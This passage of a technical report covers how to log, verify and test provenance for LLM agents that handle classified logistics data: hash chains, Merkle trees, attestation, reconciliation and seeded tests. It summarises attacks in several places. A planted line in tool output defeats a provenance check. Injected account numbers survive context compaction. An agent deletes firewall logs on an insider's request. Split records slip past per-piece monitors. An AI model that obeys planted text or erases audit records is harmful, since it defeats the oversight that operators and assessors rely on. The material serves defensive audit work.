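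The log entry for a policy decision must record more than the fact that a request was permitted. Tallam reports a fault in a commercial AI platform whose gateway was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When the gateway failed to connect a session to its workspace, it silently gave the session a wider scope, and later requests accessed resources outside the intended boundary. A log showing only that requests were permitted would look normal. An assessor could find the fault only if each entry also recorded the scope and the version of the rules that the gateway had used.

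The model should not write these entries, because it may misreport what it read or why it acted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) assigns this job to the *harness*, meaning all the code that runs between calls to the model. The harness must also be protected against false claims about where data came from. In a study the paper cites, one line planted in a tool's output defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working once the software tied each result to the call that requested it and ignored any claims about origin in the text.

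Existing agent logs often lack much of what the table lists. The same study replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor and found that the logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. Without timestamps, a monitor cannot apply a 30-day limit. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that agent systems often record sources or tool calls, but that few link these records to the history of memories or to the work of other agents. No benchmark in the survey's catalogue covers the whole chain from source to output, so a provider cannot cite a public score for it.

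Providers can use an existing format. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) notes that a system called PROV-AGENT extends PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's general standard for provenance, to interactions between agents. A standard format makes it easier to join logs from different suppliers, but officials still have to agree on names for units, datasets and labels.

### What the six agencies recommend

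The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say operators should monitor all of an agent's operations, including internal processes, and not only its inputs and outputs. That covers user prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, reasoning, decisions and actions, as well as changes to identities and privileges. Logs should show which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved, with the results in human-readable form. When one agent delegates to another, there should be a recorded chain of grants and an expiry time.

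The agencies also want agents to state where the key parts of an answer came from. These references help readers, but they are weak evidence because the model writes them. The guidance partly addresses this weakness by recommending several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. If agent O cites only the readiness report but the harness recorded it also opening inbox item 87, the difference is worth investigating.

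The agencies warn that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce very large logs, and that much of the content is repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. They recommend storage-efficient methods that keep the critical information. Measurements by Shah and Kathrotia suggest that provenance takes little storage. Their records average 524 bytes because they hold only identifiers, labels and fingerprints, with a pointer to the full text elsewhere. A run with a thousand recorded steps therefore needs about half a megabyte. A provider that cites cost as a reason for logging little should say whether it means the cost of storing the full text or the provenance records.

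Localised logging rarely gives full visibility. The agencies' unified audit log addresses this fragmentation, but tools outside the monitoring boundary are harder to deal with. Suppose agent O calls a search tool that consults two databases. The agent's log may contain only the tool's name and its answer. A cautious monitor would label the answer with every dataset the tool could have consulted, which produces false alarms but keeps the gap in the log visible. A provider can reduce those alarms by making the tool report which datasets it consulted.

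The agencies wrote their logging advice for many kinds of organisation, and it does not mention classification labels or the domain a record came from. A provider could follow all of it and still have a log that nobody can use to count datasets by domain.

### The matching controls in SP 800-53

SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has nine controls that directly concern provenance records.

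| Control | Subject | What it has to cover here |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2 | Choice of events to log | Reads, messages, memory writes, summaries and gateway transfers |
| AU-3 | Content of each entry | The usual time, place, identity and outcome, plus labels, purpose and inputs |
| AU-12 | Generation of entries | Every component that handles data, including tools and sub-agents |
| AU-6 | Review, analysis and reporting | Comparison of joined entries with the forbidden list |
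| AU-16 | Logging across organisations | Identities and workflow identifiers that survive a move to another authority |
| AC-4 | Control of information flow | The gateway's decision on each transfer, and the rule behind it |
| AC-16 | Security and privacy attributes | Labels that stay attached when an agent rewrites the text |
| AC-23 | Protection against data mining | Unusual patterns of queries against a dataset |
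| SI-4 | System monitoring | Alerts when a delivery would complete a combination |

An organisation can comply with most of these controls and still miss the combination. An entry that names the account, file, time and result satisfies the basic purpose of AU-3 even if it omits labels and inputs. AC-23 is better suited to cases where someone extracts a lot from one database, although its title sounds closest to the problem. The agents in the example read only one record from each dataset. AU-16 and AC-16 matter most because the combination spans three authorities and passes through two rewritten messages.

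Organisations also choose which controls to adopt. The Wisconsin Department of Administration's *Audit and Accountability Standard* (2022) follows SP 800-53 but says that the state's baselines may not include every control in it. An assessor therefore learns little from a provider's statement that it "complies with SP 800-53" until the provider shows which controls it means and what each covers.

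### Which US rules on logs are in force

On 22 May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded M-21-31, the 2021 memorandum that set logging requirements for US federal agencies. It did so because some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of logs without clear use, had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. A provider that offers compliance with M-21-31 as evidence is therefore citing a withdrawn rule.

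The new memorandum requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. Searchable logs can be analysed immediately, while retrievable logs may first have to be restored from an archive. However, the memorandum's maturity scale requires only three months of searchable logs at Level 3, which agencies must reach within 320 days after a new reference architecture is published. Only Level 4, the highest, requires six months. Three months is long enough for the 30-day rule in the logistics example, but a rule that covered half a year would need six.

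The memorandum requires logs to record the identity behind each operation, the items accessed, changed or destroyed, and accurate timestamps from a traceable source. It does not require them to record purpose, sensitivity labels or the inputs used to produce an output. It also excludes national security systems and certain systems of the defence department and the intelligence agencies, so it probably would not apply to the logistics agents.

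The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, published their rule in *Collection and Sharing of Audit Data* (2011), also called Intelligence Community Standard 500-27. The standard requires logs to record successful and failed access to files, imports and exports of information, and access to the logs themselves. Each entry must include the time, type of event, system, user or process, items involved and outcome. Agencies must review the data at least weekly. In the logistics example, a weekly review of *joined* logs would have found the day 9 combination by day 16, almost a week before the planner received the answer.

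The standard predates language-model agents, and the details it requires do not include labels, purpose or delegation. It is also unclear whether the standard still applies. The copy that ODNI released in 2016 gives no expiry date, and ODNI no longer updates its archived *Enterprise Audit* page, which links the standard to a format for exchanging audit data. A provider that relies on the standard should confirm its status with the agency concerned. A defence logistics system may well fall outside both documents, in which case the authorising official must consult the department's own rules.

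### How summaries and memories lose their sources

A language model's context, the text it can take in at once, is limited in length. When the history of a long task approaches that limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called *compaction*, and the agent continues from the summary. Suppose agent O compacts its history on day 10 and keeps the sentence "Unit 7 needs outside transport because its vehicles are unavailable". If the harness treats that sentence as new text, the log will record no sources for it, and anything agent O writes from it on day 15 will look harmless.

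Fei and colleagues studied a closely related problem, the loss of information about who wrote a message. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time, the software put the summary back into the conversation as a user message, although a model had written it and it could include material from documents and tools. Taking the latest user message as the request gave the user's own words at 96.2% of the points where a request began in Claude Code, but gave the summary after every compaction. A log that filled its purpose field this way would record the model's summary as the user's request at those points.

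The error matters for systems such as Progent, which works out an agent's permissions from the user's request. In one test, the user gave a landlord's account number, and the agent then read a notice with a different number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

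Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any check that sees only text. Let p_L be the probability that the check accepts a value when a legitimate source wrote it, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. Then:

> p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the texts the check receives in the two cases. The total variation distance, TV, measures how different they are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. If they are identical, the check cannot distinguish the two cases, however capable its model is.

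The proof concerns permissions, but the reasoning also applies to aggregation. The sentence "a third of the unit's vehicles will be unavailable" reads the same whether the agent combined two datasets or copied it from a staff newsletter. A better summary or text filter will not recover the difference, so the monitor has to get the sources from outside the text. Fei and colleagues propose a similar remedy for permissions, in which the software authenticates each user message on arrival and keeps it unchanged through compaction, so the permission system reads the original while the agent reads the summary. In 40 test sessions under attack, no action by the attacker succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. The tests used replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has yet shown the remedy working in a production harness. A provenance monitor could likewise keep the labels in a separate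 store.

Shah and Kathrotia treat compaction as one of eight *state transfers*, points where the harness moves information from one place to another. They specify a record for each transfer.

| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A document or tool result enters the context | Source, labels, fingerprint and the tool call |
| Context assembly | Instructions and memories enter the context | Fingerprints, and decisions to admit memories |
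| Compaction | A summary replaces earlier text | Identifiers and constraints kept or dropped, pointer to the original |
| Memory write | The agent stores something for later | Sources, labels and writer |
| Consolidation | Software merges stored memories | Sources, authority and replaced entries |
| Action | The agent calls a tool or sends a message | Arguments, inputs, approval and time |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Restored snapshots and effects that remain |
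| Delegation | A sub-agent receives a task | Sources, labels and permissions passed on, and the result |

Memory needs particular care because it lasts. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, merging memories kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label of authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. They also point out that the original text has to be kept as long as any memory that came from it. This can conflict with a fixed retention period. If a harness deletes its logs after a year and agent O still uses a memory from day 9 six months after that, the memory links to an entry that no longer exists. The provider has to keep the entry longer or delete the memory with it.

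Rollback can leave traces that ordinary logs would not show. In another cited study, the server that ran the model kept working data from an abandoned branch of a task, and this changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. An agent might therefore still draw on the readiness report after a rollback has removed it from the request.

To test their design, Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 tasks, half of them with a deliberate fault. The six kinds of fault included lost constraints, reused approvals and sub-agents that exceeded their limits.

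| Type of log | Faults detected | False alarms in fault-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| OpenTelemetry, a common tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Full state-transfer records | 98.3% | 0% |

With the full records, the researchers could trace 98.3% of the faults to the step that caused them. Without the links between inputs and outputs, they could trace only 48.3%, a larger drop than removing any other group of fields caused. This is good evidence that these links matter. The 98.3% rate should not be assumed to hold for aggregation, because the researchers designed both the logging software and the test, and no fault involved combining information across security domains.

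Shah and Kathrotia also suggest ways to keep an agent's text from accumulating every source label. The harness can summarise groups of sources separately, record the sources of each claim, or replace old documents with placeholders that the agent can reopen. In a software repair study they cite, agents using placeholders solved as many problems as agents using summaries, and cost less to run. Placeholders also help reveal aggregation, because reopening a document creates a new log entry.

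### A joined log is itself an aggregation

A log that combines records from the three domains can itself be an unauthorised aggregation. If it includes the text of message 2203, it contains the Secret assessment, which none of the three domains may hold. Even without the text, the entries show that staff in several places are examining unit 7's vehicles and departure, from which an adversary could conclude that a deployment is near. The authority that classifies the data should therefore also decide the log's classification. ODNI already requires agencies to mark audit data at the appropriate level and restrict access to people who need it.

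One solution is to send all the logs to a system authorised to hold Secret information and join them there. With the full text, reviewers can look for unlisted combinations as well as listed ones. However, the allied organisation might refuse to send its log to another country's Secret network. The monitor would then still detect the combination on day 9, but would miss the planner receiving it on day 22. If the logs arrive in nightly batches, the alert will come after the message has left. The alert also has to travel back down to an unclassified domain. It might contain only an instruction to suspend W-17, which would give the security officer there little to investigate with.

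Each domain could instead send only dataset names, labels, dates, recipients' authorisations and hashed identifiers. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using keyed hashes for fixed identifiers in audit records and keeping the full text in a restricted store. A keyed hash turns "unit 7" into a code that nobody can reproduce without a secret key. With an ordinary hash, anyone could compute the code for each unit and find the match, because an army has a limited number of units. Three dataset names beside the same code within 30 days are enough to trigger the logistics rule.

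This method fails when the domains spell the unit's name differently, because even a small difference produces an unrelated code. The monitor also has no text to examine, so it cannot detect an unlisted combination or one whose missing part came from an unlabelled email. The domains must either share the key or trust one service to do the hashing, and anyone who obtains the key can identify the units.

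The logs can also stay where they are, with the monitor querying each domain when it needs to. The Office of Management and Budget allows decentralised storage if the agency's top-level security centre has ready access. But its memorandum covers logs inside one agency, and the logistics example involves an ally that may not answer. When agent O opens inbox item 87, the operations monitor would ask logistics which datasets lie behind it. Logistics has to return the names of the two datasets, not just the number, because if the summary had already drawn on the readiness report, the monitor would count that report twice and get three datasets instead of two.

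Querying logs that stay in their own domains detects an aggregation only if something triggers the query. A monitor that queries other domains only after a local alarm would never do so in this example, because no local count reaches three. It would have to query the source of every incoming message, and it would still miss a combination if the other domain had deleted its entries or was offline. An unanswered query should therefore count as unknown, not zero. The answers also accumulate where the queries originate, and over time they form a smaller joined log that needs its own classification.

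Hashed identifiers are the best basis for continuous monitoring under the logistics rule, because the rule depends only on the unit, dataset, date and recipient. After an alert, a few cleared investigators can bring the relevant text together on a Secret system. A rule that depends on what the text means would require the text from the start, and the provider would then need the agreement of all three domains to send it.

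## How a provider can prove that the records are intact and complete

A provider normally runs both the agents and the software that logs them, so it could rewrite the log before an assessor sees it. An honest provider may also lose entries without noticing. An assessor therefore has to check that the log is *unaltered* (every entry is still as the software wrote it), *complete* (every relevant event has an entry) and *true* (the entries describe what happened).

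The operations agent read the readiness report on day 9. If an administrator later changes that log entry to "canteen menu", the log is altered. If the agent fetched the report through a tool that logs nothing, the log is unaltered but incomplete. If the entry says the transport officer requested the report when another agent did, the log is untrue, though it may be unaltered and complete.

| Technique | What it can show | What it leaves open |
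|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with an outside timestamp | Nobody has changed the entries since a given time | Whether every event got an entry, and whether the entries were true |
| Remote attestation | A particular version of the monitor was running | Whether all traffic went through it, and whether its rules were good |
| Reconciliation | Which events one record has and another lacks | Events that neither system recorded |
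| Statement signed by management | Who takes responsibility for a claim | Whether the claim is true |

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise operators to isolate agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. This prevents the agent from altering the logs, but an administrator could still do so.

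### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Much of the work on tamper-evident logs builds on *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999). The paper describes a method for keeping a log on a machine that an attacker may later take over. The method stops the attacker from reading the entries written before the takeover, and from changing or destroying them undetected.

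A hash chain relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same code. The software computes each entry's code from the entry itself and the previous code, so changing one entry changes every later code.

A toy function shows this on four entries from the operations log. It multiplies the previous entry's code by 7, adds the number in the current entry and keeps the last three digits. Entry 1 has the code 87, so entry 2 gets the code 121, because 7 × 87 + 512 = 1,121. An administrator then replaces "readiness report 512" in entry 2 with "canteen menu 340".

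| Entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened inbox item 87 | 087 | 087 |
| 2. Read readiness report 512 (now "canteen menu 340") | 121 | 949 |
| 3. Sent message 2203 | 050 | 846 |
| 4. Opened inbox item 91 | 441 | 013 |

If the administrator changes only the text, an assessor who recomputes the codes gets 949 for entry 2 but finds 121 in the log. A more careful administrator would also replace that code and the ones after it. The log would then be consistent, and only someone who had noted the final code, 441, before the change could tell that the log had been altered.

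Schneier and Kelsey close this gap with a secret key that changes after every entry. Their conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the construction. Without the encryption that hides the entries, it is:

> Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, entry j)
>
> Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)
>
> Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ)

Y is the code in the chain. Z is a message authentication code, a check value that only someone with the key A can compute. After each entry, the machine hashes the current key to produce the next one, then destroys the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds A₅ but cannot recover A₂ to forge the check value for entry 2, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. A separate trusted machine keeps the first key and can recompute all the others.

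Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the machine controls what it logs from then on. They also note that cryptography can reveal missing entries, but that preventing deletion requires write-once media, such as a paper printout. Where a fast and reliable connection exists, it is simpler to send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. An assessor should also find out who runs the trusted machine. A provider that keeps the first key can rewrite the whole log, so the authorising official or another outside party should hold it.

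The same paper describes how machines can link their logs by exchanging codes. In the logistics example, when the agent sends message 4410, the software could attach the latest code from the logistics log, and the operations domain would store it. If a logistics administrator later rewrote an earlier entry, the chain would no longer match the stored code. No one can read the entries from the code alone, so the domains can exchange codes without sharing their logs.

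### Merkle trees and outside timestamps

An assessor who checks a plain hash chain needs every entry, or at least every entry's hash code, up to the one being checked. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. To build the tree, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the codes in pairs, and repeats this until a single code, the root, remains.

```
                 root = H(AB, CD)
                /                \
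        AB = H(A, B)          CD = H(C, D)
         /       \             /       \
        A         B           C         D
     entry 1   entry 2     entry 3   entry 4
```

To prove that the log contains entry 3, message 2203, the provider gives the assessor the entry and the codes D and AB. The assessor computes C from the entry, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD, then compares the result with a copy of the root that the provider could not have changed. A proof takes two such codes for a log of four entries, seven for a hundred, and about 20 for a million. The assessor doesn't have to see the other entries, which helps when entries from several domains would together be Secret. The proof shows that the tree includes the entry, but not that the provider logged everything.

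The copy of the root has to come from outside the provider. In outside timestamping, the provider regularly sends the latest root to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. Any later change to the entries that root covers is detectable. The provider can still rewrite entries before it sends the root, so an hourly timestamp leaves up to an hour for tampering.

Roots can also go into a transparency log, an append-only list that others can check, or onto a public blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares these options. According to the paper, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audit. If the parties have agreed on an auditor, a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain is justified when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. The three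 logistics domains already exchange data under an agreement that could name an authority, so they have little need for a blockchain. A classified network might also be unable to reach one.

### Agent Flight Recorder and AEGIS

Agent Flight Recorder combines these techniques in a prototype for AI agents. Each event has fields for the proposed action, the policy check, human approval, execution, effects, sources, code versions and delegation. When one agent delegates to another, the new event includes the hash of the parent event in the first agent's log, so an investigator can follow the task from one organisation to the next.

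The recorder chains the events and puts every hundred into a Merkle tree. It then hashes the tree's root Mₜ together with the previous result:

> Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

If someone removes a whole batch, the next root, R, no longer matches. Only R goes onto the blockchain. The recorder can encrypt the full content of each event under a separate key, so an assessor investigating three events can receive only those three keys. The provider must keep the content safe, because without it R proves only that a log existed.

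Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions and recorded how often each configuration detected it.

| Configuration | Edited entry | Deleted entry | Reordered entries | Forked log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle tree | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, tree and blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

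The chain alone missed edits and deletions of the last entry because no later entry could expose the change. In a fork, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. For example, a provider could show the operations domain one history and the allied organisation another. Both versions are internally consistent, so only a root published externally reveals the fraud.

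These detection rates mostly confirm that the software does what the mathematics predicts, and the designers ran the tests themselves. The overhead measurements are more informative. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, against 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest one per cent took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder signs a transaction at the end of each batch. Based on measured usage, publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost a projected $2.30 or so on a low-fee blockchain network. A provider can hardly argue that tamper evidence is too slow or too expensive for agents that already wait seconds for a model's reply.

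*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) is mainly a firewall. It intercepts each tool call before it runs, searches the arguments for signs of an attack, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It signs a record of every decision with the agent's own key and adds the record to a hash chain. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

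The tests measured blocking, and none involved tampering with the log. They also provide little evidence about aggregation, because AEGIS searches for 22 patterns, such as database attacks and attempts to open password files, and a request for unit 7's readiness report matches none of them. Yuan and colleagues leave to future work the risks that arise when one agent's output becomes another's input.

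*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the signed chain in AEGIS its highest grade for integrity and concludes that tamper-evident logging is feasible in practice. An assessor should not rely on this grade alone, because anyone who holds the signing keys can sign a new chain with different entries. If the provider holds them, the signatures protect the log against tampering by outsiders but not by the provider.

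Shah and Kathrotia point out that both systems centre on tool calls and record neither compaction nor the merging of memories. AEGIS also does not cover calls that bypass its software, and Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude completeness from their goals because a recorder cannot protect an event that never reaches it.

A system can make its records more complete by writing the log entry before it lets the agent act. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes such a design and calls its audit trail complete because no action can run without an entry. This holds only for actions that go through the system, not for any that bypass it. An assessor can check the design by disconnecting the log store and trying a read, which should fail.

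### How hardware proves which monitor was running

The software that writes a log also writes any statement about its own condition, and as Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, puts it, "the witness is also the suspect". Remote attestation moves part of the proof into hardware. It usually works as follows:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software, and a security chip combines the hashes in special registers. The final values depend on exactly which components the machine loaded and in what order.
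2. A verifier outside the machine sends a random number, called a nonce.
3. The chip signs the register values and the nonce with a key that it holds. The signed result is a *quote*.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and relies on the chip's manufacturer to vouch for the key.
5. The verifier compares the register values with reference values, which are those that the approved software should produce.

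The nonce prevents the provider from replaying a quote from a day when the right monitor was running. Someone independent also has to review the monitor's code, build it and calculate the reference values. If the provider supplies the values without the code, a match shows only that the provider ran the software it had chosen.

Sokolov linked a quote to an agent's record by including a hash of the recorded outcome in the data the chip signs. In a small experiment, the verifier accepted a valid quote, detected a changed measurement representing a swapped model, and rejected an old quote and a forged outcome. The experiment used a software emulation of the chip, a synthetic agent record, and a placeholder measurement instead of a hash of a real model. It therefore shows that the procedure is workable but gives no guarantee about real hardware.

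A genuine quote would not prove that the monitors can detect aggregation. The three monitors in the logistics example could run exactly the approved code, produce valid quotes every day and still miss the combination on day 9 because their design is flawed. The measurement also has to cover the list of forbidden combinations. If the list is in a file that the machine doesn't measure, an administrator can empty it and the quote will still match.

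An attestation quote also does not show that traffic went through the monitor. If the operations agent reads the readiness report through an unmonitored tool, the monitor's code and measurement do not change. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway that handles an agent's tool calls, which would make a bypass harder. They have not built this, and a stolen attestation key or a route outside the gateway would still defeat it.

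Designers can also put a monitoring probe in the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents such a system for agents on supercomputers, also called AEGIS but unrelated to the firewall. The probe observes the requests that programs make to the kernel, and a central verifier combines the evidence into a graph of access across the whole cluster. This can detect when an agent opens a file without using its usual tools, but only on machines that run the probe.

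An administrator who controls the operating system might still interfere with software on the same machine. *Right to History* (2026) proposes running the recorder in a hardware enclave, a protected area that even privileged software should not be able to alter. This would protect the recorder against hostile administrators as well as untrusted agents, but the assessor would have to rely on the hardware manufacturer instead of the administrator.

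### Reconciliation as the test of completeness

Cryptographic checks on the agent's log cannot reveal events that were never logged. Fei and colleagues met the same problem on a small scale. Authenticating each user message did not reveal an omitted one, so their design needed a separate count. For a whole system, the count must come from another source. Reconciliation compares two independently kept records of the same activity to find entries missing from one of them.

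A data platform is a good source for the second record because it has to handle every request it answers. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that an organisation should rely on the log of the system an agent acts on and treat the agent's own account only as a claim. It criticises recent guidance from three US agencies for listing the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor but leaving out identity records, such as access tokens, which agents do not write. The author has a commercial interest in security services, but the argument depends on who controls each record.

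In the logistics example, suppose the platforms that hold the four datasets served the agents 10,000 reads in 30 days, and the agents' log contains 9,940 of them, or 99.4%. The combinations forbidden by the classification guide have only three parts, so one missing read can complete a combination whose other two parts are in the log. The 60 reads missing from the log could therefore complete up to 60 forbidden combinations, each about a different unit. Even without any logged reads, they could form 20 complete combinations.

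If the log loses reads at random, the chance that it contains all three reads of a given combination is:

> 0.994³ ≈ 0.982

About 1.8% of combinations would then have at least one read missing, and a provider could include that figure in its stated miss rate. Losses are seldom random, however. A tool that bypasses the log does so every time, and if all the readiness reports come through that tool, the monitor will miss three of the four possible combinations, because those three need a readiness report.

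The provider therefore has to account for each missing read. This is easiest if the platform numbers every read and returns the number with the data, so that the agent's software can log it too. The assessor then obtains both lists for the same period, matches the numbers and examines any unmatched entries in either list. Comparing totals is not enough, because 60 duplicate entries would offset 60 missing ones.

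An investigation might explain the 60 reads like this:

| Reads | Explanation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | The platform sent the same record again after a network fault | None, if the log contains the first delivery |
| 12 | The two systems put reads around midnight on different days | None, if the reads appear in the log for the adjoining period |
| 7 | A search tool fetched records without logging them | The monitor has a gap, and each read needs checking |

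All 60 reads now have an explanation, but the last seven are the most worrying. If one of them was a read of unit 7's readiness report on day 9, the operations agent had three datasets although its log shows only two, and the monitor could not report the combination as it should have. An assessor who stops once every discrepancy is explained would miss this.

Entries in the agent's log that have no matching read in the platform's log also need attention. Such an entry may mean that the agent used a saved copy, that the platform lost part of its log, or that someone invented the entry.

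The same comparison works for other records. The gateways can match messages leaving one domain with those arriving in the next, as with message 4410 and inbox item 87. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically comparing the register of authorised agents with the agents that are running, which could reveal an agent that nobody had connected to the log. Memory is harder to check because an agent that reuses something it stored on day 1 makes no new request to the platform, and the harness may be the only source of a record of that reuse.

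Reconciliation depends on the two records being independent. If the provider also runs the data platforms, one administrator could delete the same reads from both logs, and one fault could affect both. If the platform logs show only a shared account name, the provider cannot use them to tell one agent from another. The logs may also be deleted before anyone needs them. TechRadar describes 90 days as a typical retention period, whereas Google took about four months to confirm one incident involving its agents. Reconciling every day avoids that problem and finds a bypass sooner.

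### Statements signed by the provider's management

A provider may also offer a statement signed by a senior manager. This too is an attestation, but a person makes it on behalf of the organisation. The signatory usually asserts that the organisation has certain policies and controls and that, to the best of their knowledge, these operated over a stated period. The annual certificate that the US Army accepts from system owners is an example.

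Liability for a false statement depends on the contract and national law. In the United States, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to obtain payment from the federal government may be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but excludes honest mistakes. An individual who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency may also face criminal charges. The risk of liability or prosecution gives managers a reason to ask questions before they sign.

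The manager's statement is still not good evidence about a specific behaviour. The manager probably did not examine the message from day 9 and relies on reports from staff, who rely on the same logs that the assessor is trying to verify. A general claim that the agents are monitored would also be true in all three logistics domains, even though the monitors there miss the combination.

A signed statement is more useful for facts that technical records cannot easily show, such as who holds the signing keys, whether the agents have other routes to the data, and whether the provider has disclosed every known fault. The assessor can also ask a manager to sign a narrower statement, for example that the platforms served 10,000 reads in a given month, that the log contained 9,940 of them, and that seven of the missing reads came through an unmonitored tool. The assessor can check each figure against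 the platforms' records, and the manager can no longer use general wording as an excuse.

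## What controlled tests show about detection

Even a complete and unaltered log doesn't show that a monitor would have reported a forbidden combination. A seeded test can show this for one case. Someone stages a forbidden combination and checks whether the monitor reports it. With enough tests, the provider can estimate the proportion of misses, which its claim has to state.

### How to build a set of seeded tests

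Testers start from the classification guide. In the logistics example, its single rule forbids combining any three of the four datasets, so there are four combinations to test. Testers should stage them with an invented unit, say unit 31, that has plausible records in all four datasets, because combining a real unit's records would put a genuine Secret assessment on an unclassified network. The authority that classifies the data should check that the invented records reveal nothing sensitive. Unit 31 must also look like any other unit, or a provider could pass every test with a monitor that reports only unit 31.

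The testers then vary how the combination comes together.

| What varies | Values in the logistics tests | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Each of the four combinations | A dataset whose reads never reach the log |
| Number of agents | 3, 6 and 12, including sub-agents | Labels that get lost when agents hand over work |
| Time span | 1, 9 and 29 days | A history that the monitor clears too early |
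| Wording | Copied text, summary, conclusion only | A filter that looks for familiar text |

Testing every combination of values takes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 tests. The tests in which the agent passes on only a conclusion are probably the hardest for a text filter to catch. For example, if the planner asks whether unit 31 will have enough vehicles and the agent answers "no", the planner gets the assessment without any figures or dataset names appearing in the answer.

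Each test should run while the agent does its ordinary work. In nine days, a busy agent may handle hundreds of requests about other units, compact its history and store memories. A label can be lost at any of these steps, and a test on an idle system would skip them.

A monitor that raised an alert for every message would catch every forbidden test case, so each forbidden case needs to be paired with a permitted one that differs in one respect.

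| Forbidden test | Permitted twin |
|---|---|
| Three datasets about unit 31 | Two about unit 31 and one about unit 32 |
| The third dataset arrives on day 29 | The third dataset arrives on day 40 |
| The recipient uses an unclassified system | The recipient has a Secret clearance and uses a Secret system |
| Three different datasets | Two datasets, one of which arrives twice |

An alert for a forbidden test counts as a detection, no alert counts as a miss, and an alert for a permitted twin counts as a false alarm. Testers should measure delay from the moment the information is combined, and note whether the alert came before delivery. An average delay can mislead. If a monitor reports 95 combinations immediately and five after 13 days, the average is just under 16 hours, though no alert had a delay close to that.

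### What canaries add

A canary is a planted item that no permitted task should touch, such as a readiness report for a unit that doesn't exist. Once testers have excluded backups and search indexes, which touch everything, any access to the canary should trigger an alert. Canaries therefore cause few false alarms, and they work without a list of forbidden combinations. They can expose an agent that reads more widely than its tasks require, but they would not expose the combination on day 9, because the agents had good reason to read every record in it.

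Planted details can also test the routes between domains. Suppose testers enter 347 litres of an unusual coolant in unit 31's stock list and later search all three domains for that figure. If they find it in a partner-domain message whose label doesn't name the stock list, the reference to its source was lost between domains. Testers learn little if they don't find the figure, because an agent may have written "plenty of coolant" instead.

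### Checking the pieces and checking the whole

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, ran the experiment closest to the logistics example. In one of its cases, three agents preparing a customer-support handover hold six, five and five fields of a 16-field incident record, and a coordinating agent proposes to send the whole record to a support address. The monitor can identify the protected record only if it sees all 16 fields. The researchers replayed the same proposals under a rule that forbade the transfer and a rule that permitted it, and changed only how much the monitor could see.

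| What the monitor checks | Forbidden transfers that went through | Permitted transfers that went through |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece separately | 413 of 480 (86.0%) | 459 of 480 |
| All the pieces together | 0 of 480 | 459 of 480 |

The separate checks failed for the same reason as the three domain monitors in the logistics example. Checking the whole also blocked no permitted work. Zhang and colleagues present the 86% as a measurement of the mechanism. It does not estimate how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers divided the records so that every piece would pass.

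They score the forbidden and permitted cases as pairs:

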